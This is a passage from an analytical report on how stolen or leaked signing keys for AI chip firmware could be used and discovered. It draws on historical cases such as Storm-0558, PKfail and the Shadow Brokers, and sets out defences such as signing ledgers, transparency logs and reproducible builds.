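Criminals can sign malicious firmware or sell an unlocking service. They probably gain less than they would from a key that Windows trusts, because there are far more Windows computers than AI chips, and most AI chips are in guarded data centres. Fraud may be easier, since a dealer could sell fake "unlocked" firmware or, if customers check only the certificates, use a leaked attestation root to rent out chips that don't exist.

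Security researchers could load test firmware onto their own chips without the vendor's permission and see how the hardware behaves. That might help settle arguments like the one between Nvidia and the Chinese regulator over tracking. But the signing key wouldn't let researchers read Nvidia's firmware if the company encrypts it, and working with stolen material could get them into legal trouble.

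The custodian loses control of the key whether it is stolen silently or leaked publicly. A public leak immediately damages the custodian's reputation and gives the key to many more people, but the custodian knows about the leak and can start replacing the key. After a silent theft, the custodian keeps signing with a key it wrongly believes is safe.

A state that already secretly held the key loses its advantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section. It can keep using the chips it has already unlocked, but its rivals can now unlock theirs. If its own data centres use chips that trust the same key, it also has to worry about forged firmware on those chips.

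| Who | Silent theft by a state | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of smuggled chips | Gain only if the thief helps them | Gain most, once someone distributes firmware or licences |
| Lawful owners who want limits removed | Gain nothing | Can remove limits, but risk penalties and attacks on their own chips |
| Sanctioned states without strong intelligence services | Gain nothing unless the thief shares the key | Get a key they could not have stolen, but still need chips |
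| Criminals | Gain nothing unless they work with the thief | Can sign malware, sell unlocking and commit fraud |
| Security researchers | Gain nothing | Can test chips without the vendor's permission, at some legal risk |
| Custodian | Loses control without knowing it | Loses control and reputation, but can respond |
| State that secretly holds the key | Gains exclusive use | Loses exclusive use, keeps the chips it has unlocked |
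| Governments that rely on attestation | Trust reports that may be false | Lose the assurance, but know they have lost it |

### What changes when everyone knows

Anyone can check whether a posted signing key is genuine by signing a test message with it and verifying the signature with the chip's public key. If the signature is valid, the custodian can't plausibly deny the leak. It could therefore become common knowledge within hours that the key is genuine, even if the custodian says nothing.

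Once the key is posted online, no government can claim good faith in accepting an attestation that rests only on that key. That is a real loss, but governments that know about the leak are not deceived and can protect themselves.

The earlier example, in which a state loses 100 from an unexpected violation and 10 from taking precautions, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the state has dropped its precautions because it trusts its rival's attestations. With a sound key and a 1% chance of a violation, its expected loss is 1. If the rival has secretly copied the attestation root and there is a 20% chance that it is cheating, the expected loss is 20. If someone posts the key, the state resumes its precautions and loses 10. On these numbers, the leak leaves the state 9 worse off than a working system would, but 10 better off than a silent theft would.

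This assumes that the state can resume its precautions quickly. A reserve research programme might take two years to rebuild, and the state would be exposed in the meantime. The leak could also make cheating more likely, because each side knows that the other can forge its reports and that its own honest reports prove little. A state that would have kept to the agreement may then break it out of fear that the other side will do so first.

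### Nvidia and the mining limiter

The extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network in February 2022. One of its demands concerned the Lite Hash Rate limiter, which slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of Nvidia's graphics cards. Nvidia wanted more of the cards to go to gamers, according to ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*. The limiter is a precedent for AI chip controls because Nvidia built it into products whose owners often wanted it gone. Petrie thinks his licensing firmware would probably be simpler to write than the limiter, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

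Sophos reproduces a message in which the alleged hackers threatened to leak a folder of hardware files if Nvidia did not "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that would remove the limiter. In the same thread, they claimed to be selling their own unlocker. On 1 March, Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source by Friday, 4 March.

The leaked files included two code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. Windows uses such certificates to check who made a driver or program. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* says one was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired. However, Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) quotes a Microsoft policy that still lets Windows run drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015,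 and identifies the leaked certificate that expired in 2014 as one of these.

Malware signed with a stolen Nvidia certificate appeared within nine days of the attack. Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) dates the attack to 23 February. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports that a threat analyst had seen several malicious files signed with one of the certificates by Friday 4 March. Threatpost lists a tool for stealing passwords and several for controlling other people's computers among the signed files. Most were familiar tools, so the criminals only needed to add a signature. Someone with a leaked GPU firmware key would have had to write much more code.

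The signed malware also shows that a public leak can still enable deception. Security researchers knew about the certificates within days, but Windows computers went on accepting them. The same could happen with AI chips if verification software continues to accept a leaked attestation root after its operators learn of the leak.

There is no good evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the key that protects Nvidia's GPU firmware. The hackers claimed to have card schematics and driver and firmware code. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022) reports that Nvidia confirmed the theft of employee passwords and some proprietary information. None of these accounts mentions a GPU firmware-signing key, and the two leaked certificates were for Windows software. The hackers also demanded a firmware update from Nvidia, which hints that they couldn't sign one themselves,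 but the hint is weak because they also claimed to be selling an unlocker.

In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said ran Nvidia's mining-limited graphics cards at full speed. That October, after Ethereum had abandoned mining, users found that a new Nvidia driver no longer enforced the limit. No public evidence connects either event to a stolen firmware key, so a chip control can evidently fail while its root key remains secret.

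### The PlayStation 5 boot keys

Around the start of 2026, unknown hackers published what they said were boot keys from the PlayStation 5's processor. Maruccia writes in *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild* that X quickly removed a post about them, but copies spread to a developer wiki and the message board 4chan. Tom's Hardware reports in *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* that Sony had not commented and could change the keys only in consoles it had not yet built.

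Much of the coverage relied on The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which claims that the keys let an attacker sign a custom bootloader, the program that starts the console's operating system. That would amount to a leak of Sony's root key, but nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. Joshi, in *PS5 ROM Keys Leak*, says more cautiously that the keys, if valid, make some attacks much easier.

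The keys probably can't sign anything. A processor that only checks signatures holds just the public half of the signing key, so nobody could extract the private half from it. But a processor that decrypts its bootloader must contain a secret key. Tom's Hardware's cautious reading is therefore the most plausible one, that the keys let people decrypt and study the bootloader but don't produce a jailbreak (a way around the maker's restrictions).

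Later events are consistent with this. A jailbreak called Relapse appeared in late September 2026, about nine months after the leak. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* attributes it to flaws in the browser and the kernel, the core of the operating system, and does not mention the leaked keys. Relapse worked on firmware 7.00 to 13.60 but not on the new 14.00. By 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) had reported an apparent new kernel exploit, and *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) covered another Sony patch the next day. Sony couldn't have kept fixing these flaws with updates if owners had been able to sign their own firmware.

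Relapse also shows roughly how fast a finished tool spreads. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* reports that Relapse unlocks a console in less than a minute and that users were already running pirated copies of a game released on 15 September. Sony can put some pressure on these users to update, because newer games can require newer firmware. An AI chip vendor has less leverage over a smuggler, who may be content to run the same software for years.

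AI chips could contain secret decryption keys of the same kind. Publishing one would let outsiders look for flaws in the genuine firmware, though it would not let them approve modified versions. It would also save work for anyone who later obtained the signing key, since they could start from the manufacturer's own code.

### Why would a thief publish?

Publishing the key is usually a mistake for a thief who is using it profitably. It may still make sense if the thief wants money or disruption, or expects to lose the secret anyway.

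A root key is poorly suited to extortion, the most familiar motive. Once the custodian learns from the demand that the key has been stolen, he has to replace it whether or not he pays. Suppose that replacing the key costs him 60, and that publication would raise his total loss to 100. Paying can then save him at most 40. If paying lowers the chance of publication from 90% to 50%, it is worth at most 0.4 × 40, or 16. The custodian might still pay to gain time, though he can't make the thief delete the copy.

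A thief who tries to sell the key can prove that he has it by signing a message the buyer chooses, but he can't prove that he hasn't kept a copy or sold it to someone else. A buyer who wants exclusive use will therefore offer much less than exclusive use would be worth. If the thief gets no acceptable offer, he may gain attention or revenge by publishing the key, and he would lose little by doing so.

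A state might publish the key to destroy the chip control regime. This could appeal to a government that has few chips and expects to get more if export controls collapse. If it wanted to destroy trust in the regime without giving smugglers the key, it could instead publish a newly written statement signed with the key. Everyone would then have reason to believe that the custodian had lost control of the key, but only the custodian and the thief could sign with it. The thief would still lose the benefits of secrecy, and the custodian would start replacing the key.

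A thief who has already used the key can also gain by publishing it. A forged firmware image in a rival's data centre points to a short list of suspects only while few people have the key, and publication widens that list to almost anyone. This fails if the victim has reliable records that the image was there before the leak, because they prove an earlier theft. There seems to be no public case of someone publishing a signing key for this purpose, so the motive remains theoretical. Before publishing, a state with this plan would have reason to carry out any attack it had been saving, since in the timing model a published key is useful only for a short time.

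### The Shadow Brokers

A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, in the best-documented example of a state's secret capability becoming public. The tools mostly exploited software flaws and were not signing keys, but the sequence of events is still useful for understanding what might follow a root key leak.

The group released its first batch on 13 August 2016, according to a timeline by emptywheel (2017). It also tried to auction tools, but mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017) says it failed to get the price it wanted. In early April 2017 it published the password to its auction file in a letter to President Trump. According to Tripwire, the group admitted in the letter that the auction had failed and called the release a protest. On 14 April it released a more dangerous set of tools for Windows. Its stated motive thus changed from money to protest within eight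 months, though it may also have had unstated motives.

Criminals used the tools quickly. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one tool had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world on 12 May. WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit released 28 days earlier, in April. NotPetya, another destructive outbreak that used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June, 74 days after the release.

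The 28 days are a poor estimate for AI chip firmware. According to emptywheel's timeline, the security company Avast said the first variant of WannaCry appeared in February, so the criminals already had ransomware and added a way to spread it. They also had a working exploit, whereas someone with a leaked signing key would still need firmware to sign. A leaked licence key would be closer to the WannaCry case, because using it would take very little additional software.

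Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, a month before the release, but many victims hadn't installed the update, even though it would have made them safer. The holder of a smuggled AI chip benefits from the leaked key and wants to avoid the update, so a vendor should expect a patch to help even less.

Microsoft had the fix ready because the NSA warned it after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, which draws on a Washington Post report. Neither told the public about the theft at the time, so for a while the thief, the agency and the vendor knew of the danger and most of the people at risk did not. The agency gave up a valuable tool, but it also had US systems to protect. A former NSA employee, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, said that the whole US Defense Department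 would be vulnerable if a target turned the exploit against the United States.

A state that had secretly copied an AI chip root key would face a choice similar to the NSA's if someone stole its copy. It could warn the custodian before the key appeared online, to limit the damage to its own data centres. But the NSA could report a Windows flaw without saying how it had used it, and anyone might have found that flaw through legitimate research. Nobody finds a private key that way, so the custodian would know from the warning that someone had stolen it. The state would come under suspicion unless it sent the warning anonymously. It might prefer to say nothing and hope that the second thief also keeps the key secret.

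## How have stolen and leaked keys been discovered in the past?

Copying a key leaves the original unchanged, so a custodian can't prove that a secret key hasn't been stolen. The custodian might learn of a silent theft from traces of a break-in, a signature they never made, or an informant. If the key is published, anyone can prove that it has leaked. The cases below come from PC firmware, cloud email, websites, SIM cards and Windows software, so they apply to AI chips only by analogy.

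### Testing a published key

The test for a posted key, signing a message and verifying the signature, is easy to follow in RSA, a widely used signature scheme. The public key is a pair of numbers (*N*, *e*), the private key is a number *d*, and the tester picks a random number *r* as the message. Leaving out the hashing and padding that real systems add, the key is genuine if

(*r*ᵈ)ᵉ ≡ *r* (mod *N*)

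where "mod *N*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *N*. With toy values of *N* = 33 and *e* = 3, a claimed *d* of 7 passes the test for *r* = 4, because 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16 and 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. A real *N* has hundreds of digits, and a wrong *d* would almost certainly fail.

If the person claiming to have the key won't reveal it, the random number he signs has to be new. Otherwise he could pass off one of the custodian's old signatures as his own. If the chip's fuses hold only a hash of the public key, the tester also needs the full public key. Firmware images often contain it, and the tester can check it against the hash.

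Testing a leaked key can confirm that it is genuine, but not when it got out or who had it before it appeared online. A public leak may therefore be the first sign of a silent theft years earlier.

### PKfail

The test is useful only if someone finds the key, recognises it and tells others. In a case known as PKfail, that took about a year and a half.

Most modern PCs use UEFI Secure Boot, a standard for checking the software that starts the operating system. A platform key is at the top of its chain of trust. Someone with the private half of this key and privileged access to a PC can make that PC accept any start-up program. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware code to PC makers, included a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST" in its sample code. PC makers were supposed to replace this key, but several sold computers that still relied on it.

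In December 2022, someone working for several US-based device makers put the private half of one such key in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024). The file was encrypted, but with a four-character password. A keyboard's 95 ordinary characters allow about 81 million such passwords, and standard cracking tools can try them all.

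The repository stayed public for at least four months before its author removed it, and other users' copies took five months to disappear, according to *PKfail* (2024) by Binarly, a firmware security company. Binarly was the first to report that the repository contained a private platform key, in July 2024, about 19 months after the upload. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) dates the leak to 2023, which would make the delay slightly shorter. Binarly's researchers had noticed the "DO NOT TRUST" label on some devices while building a new scanning feature, and then found the matching private key in the leaked files.

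Ars Technica reported that more than 200 device models trusted this key, while Binarly listed 364 products, and by September 2024 the count of models had risen to about 490. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that the key appeared in 230 of the firmware images that the public uploaded to a free checking service, more than any other untrusted key.

The leak was public, but almost nobody knew about it. An intelligence service that found the file in early 2023 would have had many of the advantages of a silent theft, though there is no evidence that one did. Device makers also carried on as before, and Binarly found that the leak had no visible effect on the number of firmware images with untrusted keys. But the number of affected devices fell sharply after Binarly's announcement, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found none among the devices released that year.

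Leaks of Intel Boot Guard keys are closer to the loss of an AI chip root key, because a permanent hash in the hardware ties it to the key. Matrosov and Pagani describe three such leaks. Five private keys appeared on GitHub in October 2022 among firmware files for Lenovo computers. A ransomware group published four more in April 2023 after attacking the computer maker MSI. In 2025 someone alerted Binarly to a firmware update package for Clevo devices, which turned out to contain two private keys. A custodian therefore needs to search the files it offers for download as well as other people's websites.

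A leaked AI chip key might be noticed sooner than AMI's test key was, since smugglers would have an immediate use for it. But a smuggler who found it first would have a reason to keep it secret.

### Storm-0558 and the Microsoft key

In a well-documented case of silent theft, the hacking group Storm-0558, which Microsoft and US agencies link to the Chinese state, stole a Microsoft signing key. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

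When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, which is signed data that confirms who the user is. The mail service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. A thief with the signing key can forge tokens and needs no password, much as someone with Petrie's licence key could forge chip licences.

Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company rotated its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until a rotation led to a major cloud outage in 2021. It then stopped rotating them, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. A separate flaw let tokens signed with this consumer key open business mailboxes too, so the group could use the key to get into almost any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

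The group was using the key by mid-May 2023, and possibly earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days. It broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes that it chose few targets to reduce the risk of detection. Axelrod and Iliev's model describes the same trade-off, in which each use of a secret capability may expose it.

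The State Department discovered the intrusion after its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a custom rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The rule used a log that recorded each time an application read a mailbox. The department had recorded which applications normally did this, and the rule flagged anything different. Microsoft provided the log only with a premium licence, which the Board says few, if any, of the other victims had.

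The discovery could easily have failed even with the log. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have been normal. The department rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, rather than a stolen signing key. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that someone was stealing tokens from them. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the tokens had valid signatures but that its identity system had never issued them. Microsoft took ten days after the State Department's report to trace the intrusion to a stolen key, even though it had much better records than any of its customers. The public learned of the key on 11 July, when Microsoft (2023) announced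 that it had already invalidated it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to reproduce the attack. It couldn't forge a token without the key, but it imitated the other steps and concluded that the group could not have read the emails without leaving entries in the premium log. Using the key therefore left a trace, though the theft itself may not have left a usable one.

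After Microsoft invalidated the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any new signature had to come from an intruder. The group kept trying to use the key, which helped Microsoft work out which accounts the group had entered. (The Board dates the invalidation to 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's discovery of the forged tokens two days later.) The custodian of an AI chip key could also watch for signatures from a retired key, though a thief who knew about the retirement would avoid using it.

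Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses for how the group got the key, including an insider who stole it when it was created and a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) named a probable cause. A signing system had crashed in 2021, and a snapshot of its memory containing the key had supposedly reached a network that the group could enter through an engineer's account. The company soon realised that it had never found a snapshot with the key in it, but it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024. When the Board completed its report later that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

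The theft could therefore have happened at any time from 2016 to May 2023. The group is known to have been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected but has no direct evidence. If the group took the key in 2021, the theft went unnoticed for about two years, or about seven if it took the key when Microsoft created it.

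### DigiNotar, Gemalto and Stuxnet

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures confirm that websites are genuine. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. The security company Fox-IT traced the first break-in to 17 June. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't tell the public and it missed a certificate for Google's sites. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites. DigiNotar wasn't on the list. The intruder appears to have used DigiNotar's equipment to sign the certificates without copying the keys. Outsiders couldn't have told whether the keys had been copied, because the signatures were valid either way.

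Gemalto, a large maker of SIM cards, learned of a suspected theft from the press. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had broken into the company's network in 2010 and stolen encryption keys. Each SIM card shares such a key with its phone network, and an eavesdropper who has it can decrypt calls. Gemalto replied within a week that it had noticed sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011, and that the two agencies were probably behind them. It had not connected the attacks to a theft of keys when they happened. The company said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. That may be right, but a week is a short time to rule out a theft by two intelligence services almost five years earlier.

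The makers of the Stuxnet worm signed its drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. A Belarusian antivirus company found the worm in June 2010 while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers in Iran. The earliest known Stuxnet driver signed with a stolen key dates from that January, but the date of the theft is unknown. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) found that Realtek, one of the two companies, had signed legitimate programs with its key both before and after the worm's makers used it, so Realtek apparently kept working normally while someone else had the key.

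| Case | Time from theft to discovery | Who discovered it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKfail | About 19 months from publication to the first report | An outside security company | A "DO NOT TRUST" label, then the key itself in leaked files |
| Storm-0558 | Unknown: between one month and about seven years | A customer | Unusual access to mailboxes |
| DigiNotar | 32 days until the company noticed, about ten weeks until the public did | The company, then a user in Iran | The intrusion, then a browser warning |
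| Gemalto | Almost five years, if the keys were stolen in 2010 | Journalists | The alleged thieves' own documents |
| Stuxnet | Unknown: at least five months | An antivirus company | A customer's malfunctioning computers |

No custodian in the four secret cases discovered the loss by examining the key. DigiNotar and Gemalto noticed intruders, but neither understood the full extent of the damage. In three cases, outsiders found evidence because the intruder had used the signatures on other people's equipment. In the Gemalto case, the evidence came from inside the intelligence services.

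A state that uses a stolen AI chip root key only to unlock smuggled chips in its own data centre would leave outsiders no such evidence. Using the key to forge attestations or to install malicious firmware on a rival's chips would be closer to the historical cases.

### The "Certified Malware" study

A few famous cases can't show how often thieves use stolen signing keys. Kim and colleagues searched systematically for such keys among malicious Windows programs.

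The researchers started with about 70 million files that had set off Symantec's antivirus software on customers' computers. About a million of these files had some kind of signature. The researchers removed adware and other unwanted programs, then looked up the rest on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. To be sure the files were malicious, they kept only those flagged by at least 20 products. That left 325 signed malicious files, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with the keys for 111 certificates.

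Some of these keys belonged to criminals who had obtained their own certificates by impersonating a real company or setting up a shell company. To separate these from stolen keys, Kim and colleagues checked whether each certificate had also signed harmless software, since a stolen key usually has a long history of legitimate use and a criminal with a fraudulent certificate has little reason to sign anything harmless. After applying this test and checking the files by hand, they judged that 72 certificates had probably been compromised and attributed another 27 to impostors and shell companies.

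Three more certificates belonged to developers whose computers had a virus called Induc. The virus inserted itself into programs as the developers built them, and the developers then signed the infected programs with their own keys. It spread from 180 infected developer machines to about 93,000 computers. A valid signature on malicious code therefore doesn't prove that someone copied the key. The makers of Flame, an espionage program, forged a Microsoft signature without a stolen key by exploiting a weakness in an old hash function.

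Kim and colleagues emailed 23 of the publishers whose keys appeared compromised, and eight replied. Five hadn't known about the abuse, and the other three knew only because the authorities that issued their certificates had told them. Two of the eight insisted that the antivirus products were wrong, although several other products also identified the files as malicious. Eight replies are too few for a reliable percentage, but they are consistent with the famous cases, in which custodians tended to hear about the abuse from someone else.

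Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a software publisher has no natural way to see everything that carries its signature, whereas a website owner can see when someone else is using a false certificate for its address. A chip vendor has the same problem as the publisher unless its chips report what they are running.

The researchers also estimated how long the abused certificates remained usable, measuring each from its oldest known malicious file to its revocation. Many had not been revoked when the study ended in May 2017, and leaving them out would have made revocation look faster than it was. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each of these certificates as having lasted at least until the end of the study. They estimated that 80% of the certificates were still unrevoked more than 5.6 years after their first known malicious use.

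That figure reflects slow revocation as well as slow discovery, because antivirus companies had already recognised all of these files as malicious. It also starts from the first known misuse, so it leaves out any time when the thief had the key but wasn't using it.

Even a certificate authority that learns of a theft may not know when it happened. If it sets the revocation date too late, signatures on malware with earlier timestamps stay valid, while too early a date also invalidates the publisher's legitimate programs. Kim and colleagues found seven certificates whose revocation dates were too late to stop known malware, and *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, reports the same problem.

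### Thefts missing from the record

All of this evidence comes from discovered thefts, so it underrepresents thieves who are careful or lucky. Suppose that 100 thieves each copy a key on the same day, and that each year every theft still hidden has a 10% chance of being discovered. The average theft will stay hidden for ten years, but a researcher who studies the record after five years will find only about 41 thefts, with an average time to discovery of 2.8 years.

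The record of discovered thefts also overrepresents careless thieves. If 50 of 100 thieves are careless, with a 50% chance of being discovered each year, and the other 50 are careful, with a 5% chance, the record after five years will contain about 48 careless thieves and 11 careful ones. Nobody knows the real percentages or can work them out from the record.

"Certified Malware" has this bias because a theft could enter its data only if the thief's program reached a Symantec customer and at least 20 antivirus products recognised it. When Kim and colleagues lowered the requirement to five products, the number of files rose from 325 to 1,136, though some of the extra files may have been harmless. A spy who used a stolen key on only two computers would probably be missed at any threshold. The researchers did find five certificates on malware that surfaced only after the certificates had expired,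 and they suspect that this malware had been in use, undetected, for a long time. The Kaplan–Meier method doesn't correct the bias, because it adjusts for known abuse that hasn't ended, not for abuse that nobody has found.

The record probably also leaves out some of the quickest discoveries, because a custodian who catches an intruder within an hour can replace the key and tell nobody. The published cases therefore can't give a typical time to discovery. But they are more likely to understate than overstate how long a careful thief would go undetected, and careful thieves are the greatest concern for AI chip governance. The Gemalto operation, for example, would probably not be in the table if Snowden hadn't copied the documents that described it.

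## How could forged firmware reveal a silent theft?

A signature made with a stolen key is valid, so checking it doesn't reveal the theft. Forged firmware can expose the theft only if an honest party sees the forged image and the key's custodian can show that it never signed that image. Microsoft met the second condition in the Storm-0558 case when it realised that its identity system had never issued the intruders' tokens.

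Milner, Cremers and colleagues point out in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* that nobody can detect a thief who copies a secret and never visibly uses it. If the thief does use it, detecting the theft requires someone who can tell the thief's actions from the owner's. They find that when a certificate authority's key is stolen, only the authority and the owner of the affected website can automatically recognise a false certificate. Presumably this is because only those two know which certificates are genuine.

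Milner and colleagues want tests that never give a false alarm, so that a computer could revoke a key without waiting for a person to judge the evidence. A signature that the custodian never made could provide such a test, but only if the custodian's records are complete.

Some of the work below deals directly with stolen keys, but applying it to AI chips is an inference. Using reproducible builds or numbered signatures to detect a theft is also an inference.

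### A complete signing ledger

The tamper-resistant device that holds the root key could also keep a ledger of everything it signs. Each time someone asks it to sign an image, it would

1. compute the image's fingerprint
2. write an entry with a serial number, the time, the fingerprint and the names of the people who approved the request
3. store the entry permanently, along with a hash of the previous entry, so that a later change to an old entry would show
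4. release the signature.

When someone finds a suspicious image, the custodian looks for its fingerprint in the ledger. If there is no entry, the device didn't sign the image, and someone must have used a copy of the key elsewhere.

That conclusion depends on the ledger being complete. If engineers once signed a few test images on a backup device that kept no records, a missing entry may just mean poor record-keeping. Every device that has ever held the key needs a ledger from its first day. A vendor can't create one afterwards for a key it has used for ten years, but it could start one with its next key.

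A ledger can also expose an intruder who uses the device without copying the key, as DigiNotar's intruder apparently did. The custodian could compare the ledger with its list of releases and find an entry for an image that nobody approved, even if nobody ever saw the image itself.

Licences allow a similar comparison. In Petrie's design, a chip permanently stores the highest licence number it has used. If an inspector recovers a smuggled chip that stores the number 7, but the regulator never issued that chip a licence numbered above 2, someone else has signed a licence for it.

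A private ledger is less convincing to outsiders than to the custodian. A company that had secretly signed spyware for its government might hide the entry and blame a thief. A foreign buyer would want a record the company couldn't rewrite.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only record. For firmware, each entry would usually contain an image's fingerprint, and anyone could read the list.

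The log doesn't have to send its whole contents to everyone who checks an entry. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. Suppose there are eight entries with hashes *h*₀ to *h*₇. To prove that the entry behind *h*₂ is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₃, *h*₀₁ (the hash of the first pair) and *h*₄₋₇ (the hash covering the last four entries). The verifier computes

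*h*₂₃ = H(*h*₂, *h*₃)

*h*₀₋₃ = H(*h*₀₁, *h*₂₃)

root = H(*h*₀₋₃, *h*₄₋₇)

and checks that the result matches the published root. Eight entries need three extra hashes, and a million need only about 20. This is an inclusion proof. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023), a blog post about its phone firmware log, also describes the consistency proof, a set of hashes which shows that the root has changed only because the operator added entries.

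If verifiers accept only logged firmware images, the thief must get a forged image into the log before they will accept it. The custodian can then discover the forgery by spotting an entry it did not make.

The documentation for the same log, Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, covers a stolen key. In its threat model, an attacker modifies a Pixel image and signs it with Google's key. Someone who receives the image can query the log, find no matching entry and know not to trust it. Publishing to the log is separate from signing, so an attacker can't add an entry with the key alone.

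The log covers the official factory images for the Pixel 6 and later phones. Each entry contains a readable build name and a hash that represents the operating system images. Owners can check their phones by following Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, which treats the consistency proof as optional because third parties check it continually. Few owners are likely to check their phones, so a forged image on one person's phone could easily go unnoticed.

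Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from Apple devices, makes the check automatic. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that user devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running software listed in a public log, and that it would publish the software image of every production build. Outsiders can use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency and download the software for each release.

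The Apple log covers software on Apple's own servers, and the user's device enforces the rule. A thief who ran forged software on a stolen server would get no user data, but the server would still work. An AI chip smuggler wants only a working chip, so he would lose nothing if other people's devices refused to connect to it.

A log also needs people to watch it. Its operator could show a victim a version that contains the forged entry and show everyone else a version without it. Independent witnesses make this harder by signing the log's root hash only after checking that the log has grown consistently. But transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness can't judge whether an entry is legitimate firmware. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget one or more of the necessary checks and wrongly believe they have verified the log.

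Milner and colleagues similarly criticize Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, because someone must still search it by hand for wrongly issued certificates. A chip vendor could automate this search more easily because it signs far fewer images. A program could compare each new log entry with the signing ledger within minutes.

### Reproducible builds

A ledger or log can show that the custodian signed an image, but not that the image is harmless. An intruder might have altered the firmware on the vendor's build computer before the vendor signed it.

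A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code and tools gets an image that is identical bit for bit. A reviewer reads the source code, compiles it independently and compares the result with the signed image, excluding the signature. A match shows that the signed image contains the code the reviewer read.

Together with a complete ledger, this helps to distinguish a stolen key from other problems.

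| Is the image in the ledger? | Does it match reviewed source code? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A genuine release |
| Yes | No | A compromised build computer, an unapproved signing request or an imperfectly reproducible build |
| No | Yes | A thief signed an unreleased version, or the ledger is incomplete |
| No | No | A thief signed his own firmware, or the ledger is incomplete |

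In the third row, a thief may have taken an internal test version of the firmware that leaves out the licence check, so he would not need to write any code. Because the code would be the vendor's own, only the ledger could show that the vendor never signed it for release.

Most AI chip firmware is proprietary, so outsiders can't rebuild it as they can an open-source program. A vendor might let a regulator or a few approved laboratories rebuild it under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would have to trust those reviewers, and a Chinese buyer might not accept a laboratory chosen by the US government.

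### Signatures with serial numbers

In some signature schemes, every signature carries a serial number. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the US government standard for two of them, LMS and XMSS. These two were chosen because large quantum computers would break the older standard schemes but probably not these. The paper describes firmware updates for devices that will stay in service for decades as a likely use, but it doesn't suggest using the serial numbers to detect theft.

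The private key in these schemes is a set of one-time keys, each of which may sign only one message. A hash tree like the one in a transparency log combines the one-time public keys into a single root, which is the long-term public key that a chip would store. Each signature includes the number of its one-time key and the hashes that connect that key to the root. The standard allows a single LMS tree to hold as few as 32 one-time keys or as many as about 33.5 million.

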